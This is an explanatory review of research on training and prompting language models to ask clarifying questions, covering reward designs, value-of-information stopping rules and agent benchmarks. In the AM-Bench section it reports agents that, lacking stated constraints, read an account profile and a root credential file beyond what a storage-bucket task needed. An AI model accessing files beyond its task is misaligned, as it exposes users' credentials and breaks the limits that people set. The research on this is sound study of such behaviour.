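In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the trained Gemma models to find out whether they hold beliefs about the user or only imitate the program's choices. The model with Bayesian teaching agreed with the exact program on 84% of recommendations, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either model. The Bayesian-taught model's mistakes were fairly sensible, as they tended to favour the program's second choice.

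The researchers used simple statistical models to read each language model's beliefs about the user's preferences from its internal numbers. They then altered these numbers to see whether the recommendations changed accordingly. With 50% expected by chance, the model with Bayesian teaching responded correctly 77% of the time and the other only 52%. The first model therefore seems to use its beliefs, at least partly, while the second mostly doesn't.

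Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed the beliefs they had read from each model into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the program from 84% to 86% for the model with Bayesian teaching, and from 69% to 78% for the other model. The model with Bayesian teaching therefore used its beliefs well, and most of its remaining errors came from inaccurate beliefs.

### When to calculate outside the model

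For models that don't reason at length, the evidence favours using an outside program to draw conclusions from the answers. This helped Llama 4 Scout in Battleship and the 2024 models in the BED-LLM experiments, and Filbry and colleagues found large errors in newer models when reasoning was turned off. Such models are still useful because they are fast and cheap to run. Qiu and colleagues found that a program can help even after training. In simple tasks, asking a model to state the user's preferences and letting a program choose a flight generally worked better than asking the model to recommend one.

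Reasoning models can do the updating themselves in some tasks. The evidence is strongest for tasks where the prompt gives all the probabilities, as in ProteinWorld, and there is some evidence for 20 Questions with animals. When no formula exists, the model also needs to run code. Reasoning models may not update well when they have to supply their own prior. In the biochemical study, they overwrote most of their prior at the first step.

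Like BED-LLM, a reasoning model with code leaves the arithmetic to a program, but it writes that program itself, while a developer designs BED-LLM's in advance. A fixed program can contain assumptions that don't suit the task, such as that all remaining candidates are equally likely. A program written during the conversation can adapt, but it may contain a mistake that nobody notices. Filbry and colleagues recommend giving the model more freedom while keeping an explicit record of its beliefs, which people can inspect and which carries over from one conversation to the next.

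When the target is a person's taste or intention, nobody knows the exact likelihoods, and more accurate arithmetic can't correct bad estimates of them. The results with human flight choices suggest that a trained model can sometimes handle this better than a fixed program, but those models were small and did not reason at length. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would also help reasoning models.

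Drawing better conclusions from answers also doesn't guarantee better questions. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning made models draw conclusions from evidence more like people do, but models and people still differed in how they gathered evidence.

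## Can a model be trained to ask better questions?

Developers can train a model to write a good question as quickly as any other text, without repeating BED-LLM's calculation at every turn. Statisticians call this amortisation, because it spreads one large computation during training over all later conversations. *Deep Adaptive Design* applied it to scientific experiments, with a neural network that chooses the next measurement from the results so far. A language model already turns a conversation into a reply, so developers need a way to reward it for good questions, which ordinary training tends not to do.

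### Why models answer at once

After learning from text, most chatbots are trained further on people's comparisons of possible replies, which makes the preferred kind more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this training discourages questions because the people comparing replies see only the next one. If a user asks about football without saying which sport, a confident answer about one sport may look better to them than "Which football do you mean?", because they don't see the better answer that the question would have led to. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite an earlier study that linked this kind of training to fewer follow-up questions.

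Zhang and Choi's group proposed that annotators should answer the clarifying question and read the model's final answer before choosing between the question and a direct answer. They simulated the annotators using data in which several people had answered the same ambiguous question differently. A clarifying question won only if it satisfied more of these people than a direct answer did. Training three models with seven or eight billion parameters on these choices improved the match with the expected answers by 4% to 5% over training on the usual comparison.

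Checking replies for correctness too soon doesn't solve the problem either. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply is a full program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks about such details first. A model that judges helpfulness scores the program higher. A correctness test gives both replies zero, since the program is wrong and the question isn't a program. The question scores clearly higher only when the reward includes what happens later in the conversation.

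### What to reward

Suppose the model in the dinner example asks about a birthday, then about hearing, and books a quiet restaurant that suits the party. Developers could reward the success of the whole conversation, the expected information gain of each question, or the change in the probability the model assigns to the true target, measured as the log₂ of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

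| Reward | Birthday question | Hearing question |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the conversation | 1 | 1 |
| Expected information gain | 0.11 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Change in belief in "quiet" | −0.68 bits | +0.86 bits |

The user cares about success, but rewarding success gives every question in a conversation the same credit, so even a pointless question about napkins would have earned a 1. The model needs a great many conversations before the difference between useful and pointless questions shows. Scoring each question by the change in belief does distinguish between them, but the score depends on luck. The birthday question gets a negative score only because the answer happened to make the truth seem less likely.

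Expected information gain removes the effect of luck by averaging over all possible targets and answers. For a questioner that follows Bayes' rule, it equals the average change in belief. It is harder to calculate because it requires a list of possible targets and the probability of each answer for each target. Calculating the change in belief requires only the true target, which the developers know during training.

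### First experiments

Andukuri and colleagues trained a model to ask questions that make a good final reply more likely. For each everyday request, such as which wine goes with steak, GPT-4 read a description of an invented person and wrote the ideal reply for them. Mistral 7B, a small model that could not see the description, held ten short conversations with another model that played the person. The researchers then trained Mistral on the conversation that made the ideal reply most probable. After two rounds of this training, its replies beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks. Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, so the researchers had to train it on answers too.

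Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, used information gain directly to train Llama 2 7B. The model played 20 Questions with a visible list of eight candidates, generating questions until one split the list evenly. The researchers paired that question with the poorer ones and used 55,000 such pairs to train the model to prefer even splits. The model's success rate rose from 57% to 69% on new items from familiar categories and from 51% to 61% on a wider range of things. On celebrities it rose only from 71% to 72%, though successful games became shorter. Training the model to imitate the good questions, without the poor ones for contrast, lowered success on the familiar categories to 47%.

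A fixed set of examples can't keep up with a model whose mistakes change as it learns. Later work therefore mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model plays, receives a score and adjusts. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), has the model try several continuations from the same point in a conversation. Each continuation then gets the score

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

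where r is its reward. Training makes continuations with a positive A more likely and the others less likely, so a question only has to be better than the alternatives the model came up with itself.

### Rewarding a reply for what happens later

CollabLLM is a training method that scores each reply by simulating the rest of the conversation. If h is the history, m the reply and f a possible future, the reward is

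MR(m) = average over f of R(h, m, f)

The reward R is task success plus a model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. GPT-4o-mini plays the user in the simulated futures. Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead balanced benefit and cost well, and that rewards based only on the immediate reply did worse.

Training Llama 3.1 8B this way raised its accuracy in simulated conversations from 11.0% to 16.5% on hard mathematics problems and from 9.3% to 13.0% on programming tasks. Prompting the original model to ask questions, without the training, gave 12.5% and 11.0%. The gains from training are large relative to the starting scores, but the model still failed most of the tasks.

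Another test used a different set of questions, each labelled as ambiguous or clear. After training on programming conversations, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The model had therefore become more willing to ask about anything, which explains some of the change. But the gap between the two rates also widened, to 25 points, so the model had become better at telling when it needed to ask.

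Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original and took 10.4% less time. People who used the original model with a prompt to ask questions took the longest. Some users of the trained model complained that it asked for information they had already given.

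### Rewarding belief in the right answer

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, argue that text from the web is a poor teacher of questioning. It contains plenty of questions, but seldom records what the person asking already knew, and a question that helps one person may tell another nothing new. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, therefore scores a question by its effect on the model's own belief. If bₜ is the probability that the model gives to the true target after turn t, the change is

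ΔBeliefₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

bₜ is the probability the model assigns to the target's name in a short sentence placed after the history. Calculating it requires little computation and no second model to judge the question. The full reward also includes a bonus for winning and penalties for repetition, bad formatting and long games.

The researchers set negative changes to zero. In the dinner example, the birthday question would earn nothing instead of losing points for an unlucky answer. This gave the steadiest training of the options they tried, but it also means the model can earn rewards when its belief fluctuates for no good reason, because only the increases count. Training worked best when the belief term had a weight of 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 or more.

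Auzina and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to play 20 Questions on 1,000 words and tested them on 433 others, without giving them a list of candidates. After learning to imitate example games, the model with four billion parameters won 13.3% of its games. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the whole game raised this to 24.4%, and adding the belief reward raised it to 33.7%. The other model, less than half the size, won 10.0%, 16.5% and 24.8% at the same stages. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than a hundred times larger than the four-billion-parameter model but had no special training for the game, won 14.4%. Adding the belief reward also eliminated repeated questions faster, although both methods penalised long games.

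The larger of the two models kept its lead on tasks it had not been trained on. Its success rate on murder mysteries was 28.5 percentage points higher than that of the version trained only on the game's result, and it did 11 points better at finding out what was wrong with a customer's product. When other models answered its questions in 20 Questions, its success rate stayed between 31% and 38%. However, the method needs one correct target for every training conversation, and Auzina and colleagues warn that rewarding belief in a single reference answer may be a bad fit for tasks with several good solutions.

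### ASIG: training on the model's own estimates

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained a model using the expected information gain of its questions as the reward. BED-LLM calculates the same quantity during a conversation. In their method, ASIG, the model being trained supplies the candidates and answer probabilities itself, as in BED-LLM.

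Information gain gives no credit for finishing the game, so ASIG adds a second reward. From each starting point, the model plays three questions in a row, and the total is

R = EIG(x₁) + (r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 0.81r₃) / 2.71

Here r is 5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other question. The second part is −1 if the model never guesses correctly. A correct guess on the third question raises it by 1.8, to about 0.8, whereas the most informative yes-or-no question can earn only 1. Hartmann and colleagues wanted a strong incentive to guess because the untrained model seldom did, and for the first half of training they even left out information gain.

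They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 targets from 20 categories, such as musical instruments and rivers, and tested the models on animals and plants. Each result in the table is an average over five rounds of 100 games.

| Model and category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
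| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

In one game, the target was a honey bee. The untrained 14B model learned that the animal lived in groups, ate plants and was smaller than a car. It then used its remaining questions to ask about deer, pigs, elephants and other mammals. The trained model first asked whether the animal was a mammal, then asked about size and wings, and named the honey bee on its eleventh question.

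ASIG took no longer per game than the untrained model, while BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long. Training hardly changed scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning. BED-LLM did much worse here than in Choudhury and colleagues' experiments, and on animals it lowered the 14B model's success rate. Models this small may be too unreliable at listing candidates and predicting answers for the calculation to help.

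It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better questions, because the 7B model also started naming specific animals and plants much earlier. The experiments don't separate the effects of the guessing reward and information gain. The 14B model's guessing habits and results hardly changed.

Hartmann and colleagues also tested both models on MediQ, a simulated medical consultation that ends with a multiple-choice question. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the 7B model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the 14B model. Stopping too early led to fewer wrong answers from the 7B model but slightly more from the 14B model.

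### AR-BED: a separate model of the game

ASIG's rewards are only as good as the trained model's own estimates of what the target could be and how the answerer would reply. The rewards also shift during training, because every update changes the model that calculates them. AR-BED, a method by Kriz and colleagues, avoids both problems by keeping the probability model separate from the questioner.

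They fixed a list of 200 animals, from the aardvark to the zebra, and gave each the same prior probability. For any question that the trained model writes, GPT-5 estimates how probable "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be for each animal. Bayes' rule turns these estimates into a posterior after each answer. The reward for question xₜ is then

rₜ = Σ p(θ | hₜ₋₁) Σ p(y | θ, xₜ) · log [ p(y | θ, xₜ) / p(y | hₜ₋₁, xₜ) ]

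where the outer sum runs over the animals and the inner one over the three answers. This is the expected information gain from earlier in another form, and for this list it is an exact calculation. Once training is over, the model needs neither the list nor GPT-5 to choose its questions.

The model was a small version of Google's Gemma 4, and the reward applied to both its written reasoning and the question that followed. It practised from 1,200 unfinished games that GPT-5 had played with 100 of the animals as targets. The test games used other animals from the same list of 200. These had never been targets in training, but they had been included in calculating the model's rewards. To see whether the skill carried over, Kriz and colleagues also tested the model on plants, celebrities and countries, with 50 games per category in each of three rounds.

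The trained model had a higher success rate in all four categories than the original model, whether or not the original used reasoning. It found 43% of the animals, 41% of the plants and 17% of the celebrities. Another version, trained to ask questions without reasoning first, improved on animals, celebrities and countries but got worse on plants. Turning on reasoning in the untrained model lowered its success rate in every category, so the benefit came from training the reasoning, not from reasoning alone.

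AR-BED also beat BED-LLM and an ASIG-style method in most categories, although the comparison left out ASIG's reward for winning. A game took 39 seconds with AR-BED and 2,376 seconds with BED-LLM. Each training step took 47 seconds, compared with 136 for ASIG, partly because GPT-5's estimates can be stored and reused.

Kriz and colleagues tested whether averaging out luck helped. They trained another version on the information gained from each answer, which for a Bayesian questioner equals the change in belief in the true target. This version found 34% of the animals, compared with 43% for the averaged version, and also did worse on plants and countries. It did better on celebrities, finding 23% compared with 17%.

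### The list decides what the model learns

Training on a list of 100 varied animals instead of 200 left success on animals almost unchanged, at 41%, but lowered success on plants from 41% to 28%. A model trained on a list of 100 mammals found only 17% of the animals in the tests. It did worse than the untrained model on targets that weren't mammals, which makes sense because its training had never rewarded questions about feathers or gills. It was also worse at finding mammals than the model trained on varied animals, even though it had trained only on mammals.

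Training a support assistant on a list of known faults could cause the same problem, making it worse than an untrained model at finding a fault that isn't on the list.

### Training a model to look ahead

To encourage the model to set up later questions, AR-BED can add the rewards of the next few turns to that of the current one:

R = rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂

In 20 Questions, γ was 0.5, so each question counted half as much as the one before. Training on the next question alone uses only the first term.

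The artificial diagnosis task mentioned earlier has 32 diseases and three groups of eight tests, and only one group works for a given patient. One more test identifies the working group but gives no information about the disease. A very small model trained on the next step alone avoided this test, while one trained on two steps learned to begin with it. The two-step model identified 3% of diseases after one test, compared with 5% for the one-step model, but 75% after five tests, compared with 30%. Kriz and colleagues trained each version only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

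In 20 Questions about animals, the two-step model gained only 0.017 bits more per question over three questions than the one-step model, while a typical question gained nearly half a bit. A three-step model gained 0.012 bits more. Simulated games showed some room for planning. Choosing GPT-5's opening question for its value over three turns left 18.0 possible animals on average, compared with 20.3 when it was chosen for its value over one turn. Still, a model that can ask any question can usually find another good one, whatever the earlier questions and answers were.

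### From guessing games to patients

Kriz and colleagues also report an improvement on MediQ for a separate model, which they trained on 20 Questions about diseases instead of animals, with 50 diseases each from dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology. In the test, the model asked a patient played by GPT-5 five questions. A second copy of GPT-5 then read the conversation and chose one of four diagnoses.

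| Cases | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, diseases not on the training list (95) | 90.5% ± 3.0 | 94.7% ± 2.3 |
| Other specialties (92) | 84.8% ± 3.8 | 90.2% ± 3.1 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. The trained model's questions led to four more correct diagnoses in dermatology and five more in the other specialties. Both models faced the same patients, so the separate standard errors may overstate the uncertainty in the difference, depending on how many diagnoses went from right to wrong. The average probability GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis also rose, from 76% to 79% in dermatology and from 73% to 78% in the other specialties. The result is encouraging, but nine cases is a small number, and the original model's questions already led to the right diagnosis most of the time.

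### Have the models learned a general skill?

Some of the benefit of training carries over from one subject to another. Training on animals helped with plants and countries, and training on 20 Questions helped with murder mysteries and customer service. But most of these tasks are similar in that there is one right answer, and the answerer knows it and cooperates. When Hartmann and colleagues tested a model trained on the game on medical questions, without further training, very little of the benefit remained. AR-BED's better medical result came after training on diseases, and Kriz and colleagues don't report how the model trained on animals would have done.

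The gains may also not carry over to larger models. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, and it gained much less from ASIG than the 7B model did. GPT-5 already asked almost no redundant questions in Battleship, so similar training might add little to the strongest models. It could still make small, cheap models more useful. But AR-BED's 43% on animals is far below the 93% that GPT-4o reached with BED-LLM on a similar list, so training a small model is no substitute for using a more capable one. The error margins in the AR-BED and ASIG results come from repeated games with the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

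Training a model with simulated users can make it better at questioning real ones. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and turned the rest into short requests. Qwen3-8B had to recover the missing details by questioning a simulated user, who might run out of patience. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that appeared in its final description. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped users produce images that matched a reference picture significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time. A study with real people is stronger evidence than another simulation, but these participants had a picture to match, which is a much clearer goal than that of someone still deciding what they want.

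That reward depended on the final description, so the model had to use the answers as well as ask for them. A model that practises only asking questions may not get better at using the answers. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies responding after a clarification as the remaining bottleneck in such conversations. In the MediQ test of AR-BED, all the diagnoses came from GPT-5, so the gains show that the small trained model's questions were more useful to GPT-5, but not whether that model could have reached the diagnoses itself.

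## When should a model ask, and when should it act?

Every question takes some of the user's time. A model can't use information gain to decide when to stop asking, because almost any question about an uncertain target yields some information. Decision theory instead uses the value of information, which is the expected loss that an answer would help avoid. A model should ask when this value outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise act.

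### The value of an answer

Suppose that in the dinner example, booking the wrong kind of restaurant causes the user 10 units of annoyance and asking her a question causes 1. The model starts out 70% sure that she wants a quiet place. If it books one immediately, the expected annoyance is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. If it asks whether she would like somewhere quiet or lively, it learns which kind to book and the total annoyance is 1 unit, so asking is better. If the model were 95% sure, the expected annoyance from booking immediately would be only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, so it should book without asking.

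The two options are equally good at 90%. In general, a question that settles the matter is worth asking when

1 − p > c / L

where p is the probability of the likeliest reading, L is the loss from a wrong one and c is the cost of asking. If a mistake costs 1,000, the model should ask unless it is at least 99.9% sure. If a mistake costs 2, it should ask only when it is less than 50% sure.

Most questions leave some doubt. Their value is

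V(x) = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − Σ p(y | x) · minₐ E[L(a, θ) | x, y]

where L(a, θ) is the loss from action a when the target is θ. The first term is the expected loss of the best action now, and the sum is the expected loss of the best action after hearing the answer. An answer therefore has value only if it could change what the model does.

This can rank questions differently from information gain. At the start of the dinner conversation, asking whether a guest has trouble hearing gains 0.117 bits, and asking about a birthday gains 0.107. But "quiet" remains the more likely preference whatever the user says about hearing, so the hearing question has no value. The birthday question has a value of 0.4, because a "yes" would make the model book a lively place instead. Both values are below the penalty of 1 for asking, so neither question is worth asking.

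The formula also gives a stopping rule. After each answer, the model takes the value of each possible question and subtracts the penalty for asking it. If the highest result is positive, the model asks that question. Otherwise, it acts. Suppose the model has asked about the birthday. If the user said no, the hearing question still has no value, and the model should book a quiet place unless a better question is available. If she said yes, the hearing question is worth 1.6, so the model should ask it. A model that always asked the same number of questions would get one of these cases wrong.

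Like greedy selection, this rule considers only the next question, so a model that follows it can stop asking too early. In the staircase lamp example, guessing has an expected loss of 5, while asking about both switches carries a total penalty of 2 and removes all doubt. But knowing the position of only one switch doesn't reduce the expected loss, so a model that follows the rule guesses.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same principle to let a model weigh a question's expected benefit against the user's effort. They criticise fixed confidence thresholds because developers have to tune them for each task. Some methods also ignore the stakes, treating uncertainty about a move in a casual game the same as uncertainty about a diagnosis. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a simpler formula, the expected loss without clarification minus the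 burden of clarification. It overrates any question whose answer would leave some doubt.

In practice, nobody knows the losses exactly. The benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem by using decisions that a program can solve as optimisation problems. The program calculates the regret that can arise if a particular fact remains unknown. The benchmark also includes control cases in which the hidden fact doesn't change the best plan, so a model that asks about everything wastes questions.

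### Comparing possible programs

A model has to find out where a request is unclear before it can judge how useful a question would be. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model generates several solutions and looks for a question whose answer would distinguish between them. One of the paper's examples is the request "Write a function to search for an item in a list." At least four programs fit this request. The table shows what each would return for the list 3, 5, 3, counting positions from zero as Python does.

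| What the program returns | Search for 3 | Search for 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the item is there | True | False |
| The first position, or "None" | 0 | None |
| The first position, or an error | 0 | Error |
| All positions | 0 and 2 | Empty list |

If the four programs are equally likely, asking what a search for 3 should return yields 1.5 bits of information, because two of the programs return the same result. Asking about 7 yields the full two bits, because all four return different results. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the program should return a single position, can yield at most one bit. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that open questions are more informative but probably take users more effort to answer.

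Their method, active task disambiguation, follows much the same steps as BED-LLM, with candidate solutions in place of candidate targets, but it also subtracts the cost of asking from each question's score:

U(q) = EIG(q) − c(q)

Here c(q) is the burden of getting an answer to question q. The user's answer becomes a new requirement, and in the next round the questioner considers only solutions that meet it. With code, the questioner can run the candidate programs to get their answers instead of using a language model to predict them.

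Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on 48 simple programming problems. In one version, the model proposed a test with an expected result, and a correct reference program confirmed or rejected it. After four such questions, 86% of GPT-3.5's programs were correct, compared with 71% when the model chose its questions without this calculation. The method improved Llama 3 70B's result from 79% to 88%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 80% to 82%. The method tended to help less when a model was already better at programming, and all of these models are old. Some of the benefit may also come from finding bugs, since the tests eliminate faulty programs even when the request is clear.

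The experiments always allowed four questions and gave each the same cost, so they don't test when a model should stop asking. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave that open, along with how a model can recognise that a request is ambiguous. A question that separates programs also isn't always valuable. If the user will only search for items that are in the list, the answer about 7 distinguishes between programs but doesn't help the user.

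*CONTRA* (2026) describes this problem in coding tools. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, looks for disagreements between sampled programs and asks many unnecessary questions, while models that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary ones. CONTRA looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, then uses each reply to choose the next question or stop. In tests with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones.

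### What agents do when information is missing

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. A program called a harness, or agent framework, gives the model its context and manages its use of the tools. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do with incomplete instructions in *AM-Bench*. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are vague or missing. The context here includes details such as which data source to use, and the constraints cover what the agent may access or change.

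Five models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Zhipu AI attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counts as a success only if the agent completed the task and complied with the intended constraints, including any the instructions left out. The last column shows the estimated success rate if someone had answered the agents' questions.

| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked | Success if answered |
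|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

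Vague or missing goals lowered completion by an average of 57.2 percentage points. Vague or missing constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0. Gaps in the context led agents to process the most text, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources.

Nobody answered the agents' questions during the experiment, so some unfinished runs come from agents that sensibly stopped to ask. For the estimate in the last column, the researchers replaced the result of each run that included a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This generously assumes that one question would bring back all the missing information.

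Even so, the agents' own questions would not prevent most constraint violations. When constraints were missing and an agent did ask, complete information would have prevented failure in about 65% of those runs. But agents asked in only 4.2% of the failures that complete information could have prevented. An agent has a reason to ask about a missing goal because it can't proceed without one, but when a restriction is missing, the instructions still look complete. In one task that involved creating a storage bucket, agents finished the job with or without the stated constraints, but without them they also read an account profile and a root credential file.

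Calculating the value of information wouldn't solve this. An agent that never considers that a file might be off limits sees no possible loss from opening it, so the calculation favors acting. The same problem arises when a target has a prior of zero.

The success rate is zero partly because the strict scoring holds agents to restrictions that nobody had told them about. But agents completed the tasks about as often when they knew the restrictions and respected them, so they could have avoided most violations without asking, by doing only what the task required.

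Vague goals cause a similar but milder problem. Agents succeeded more often with a vague goal than with none, but if they had received answers to their questions, they would have succeeded more often with no goal. A vague goal gives an agent something plausible to do, so it is less likely to ask.

How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. DeepSeek-V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its incomplete tasks in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). A model's tendency to ask in one product may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will behave in another. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may access and do, then the result they want, and then the inputs.

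### Is the request unclear, or only difficult?

A stopping rule needs an estimate of how likely the model is to have misread the request. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that a single confidence score combines two kinds of doubt. A shopping agent may be unsure which of many similar shirts matches a detailed description, or it may not know what size the user wants. The agent should ask the user only in the second case.

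Matsnev's prompt therefore tells the agent to rate, at each step, how incomplete the request is and how confident it is in its next action. If the incompleteness rating reaches 0.5, the agent must ask. Matsnev tested this in a simulated web shop and a simulated household, after removing details from half of the tasks. Averaged over five models, the two-rating prompt was better than two single-score methods at asking about the incomplete tasks and not asking about the others. In the household tasks, its combined score for this was 73% higher than that of the simpler method and 36% higher than that of the method that keeps earlier confidence scores in the history.

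However, the same number means different things for different models. In the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked questions in 62% of the incomplete tasks with a threshold of 0.25, 48% with 0.5 and less than 4% with 0.75, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with 0.75. If the numbers were accurate probabilities of a misreading, developers could calculate the threshold by comparing the harm of a misreading with the inconvenience of a question, and in the dinner example it would be 0.1. Instead, they have to find a suitable threshold by trial and error.

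The models' confidence in their actions was also unreliable. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate in every test. Such overconfidence can lead a model to act when it should ask. A model whose stated confidence is 95%, but which is right 70% of the time, will book the restaurant immediately and lose an average of 3, instead of the 0.5 expected at 95% accuracy.

Reporting more numbers may also distract the model from the task. Average success over all models and tests fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with Matsnev's, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

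### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

A model that asks at the right time can still ask a useless question. In an example from Li, Wu and Meng's *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for the amount of an "operating loss carryforward" from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. A model trained with their method, CIGAsk, asks which period the user means and then answers correctly.

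CIGAsk uses reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each skill and another for the final answer. To teach the model how to ask, it scores each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. This resembles the reward in ΔBelief-RL, except that a frozen copy of the model calculates it, so the scoring doesn't change during training.

This reward can't teach a model to ask if it never tries. To teach it when to ask, CIGAsk adds a reward at the end of the conversation that depends on whether the original request was ambiguous:

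| Request | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial reports. They also removed each reward in turn. The answer score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer.

| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
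|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask or answer, no training | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without the reward for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Without the reward for how to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Without either | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The untrained model asked more often when the request was clear than when it was ambiguous. After training, it asked more questions about ambiguous requests, mostly because of the reward for when to ask. The reward for how to ask made the answers after a question more accurate, but the answer score was only 0.607 when the model being trained calculated this reward itself.

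CIGAsk still asks many unnecessary questions, because most requests are clear. In this data set, about 160 of every 1,000 requests are ambiguous. The model would ask a question on about 140 of those and on 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three out of five questions would be unnecessary. With questions and mistakes weighted as in the dinner example, those 358 questions would be worthwhile if they prevented at least 36 wrong answers. If a question were as bad as a mistake, they would never be worthwhile.

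The reward of 0.3 is the same however serious a mistake would be, so CIGAsk learns a general tendency to ask that doesn't depend on the stakes. Training also requires examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. GPT-4o simulated a cooperative user who knew exactly what the request meant, and Li and colleagues have not tested the method with people.

### Too few questions or too many

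For agents that use tools, the best time to ask may be after an action has failed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to read the result of each action and then either ask the user a question or stay silent. Its reward is the change in the probability it gives to the user's true goal. Silence earns zero, so the clarifier learns to avoid questions that would probably make it less certain of that goal.

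The simulated user in training reveals information only in reply to a specific, relevant question. With a more helpful user, the clarifier could earn high rewards for vague questions.

The researchers tested the clarifier with five agents on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. It raised their average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking an average of 1.2 questions per task. A larger model not trained for this role asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. Success was highest with a moderate limit on the number of questions. Allowing more questions brought no improvement or made results worse. Deng and colleagues suggest that unnecessary exchanges distract the agent. This would fit Laban and Hayashi's finding that a long conversation can lower a model's score even when the conversation contains all the facts.

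For one of the agents, Qwen3-8B, the researchers also measured how much clarification could help. Its success rate was 15.4% with incomplete instructions, 17.8% with the clarifier and 18.0% with complete instructions and no questions. The clarifier recovered nearly all of the loss from missing information, but the agent still failed most tasks for other reasons. The differences are uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks, so a single task changes the airline result by two percentage points.

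A question also has no value if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 incomplete software tasks to examine both whether users can answer a question and which missing details affect success most. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user replies "That is irrelevant" when the background information doesn't contain an answer.

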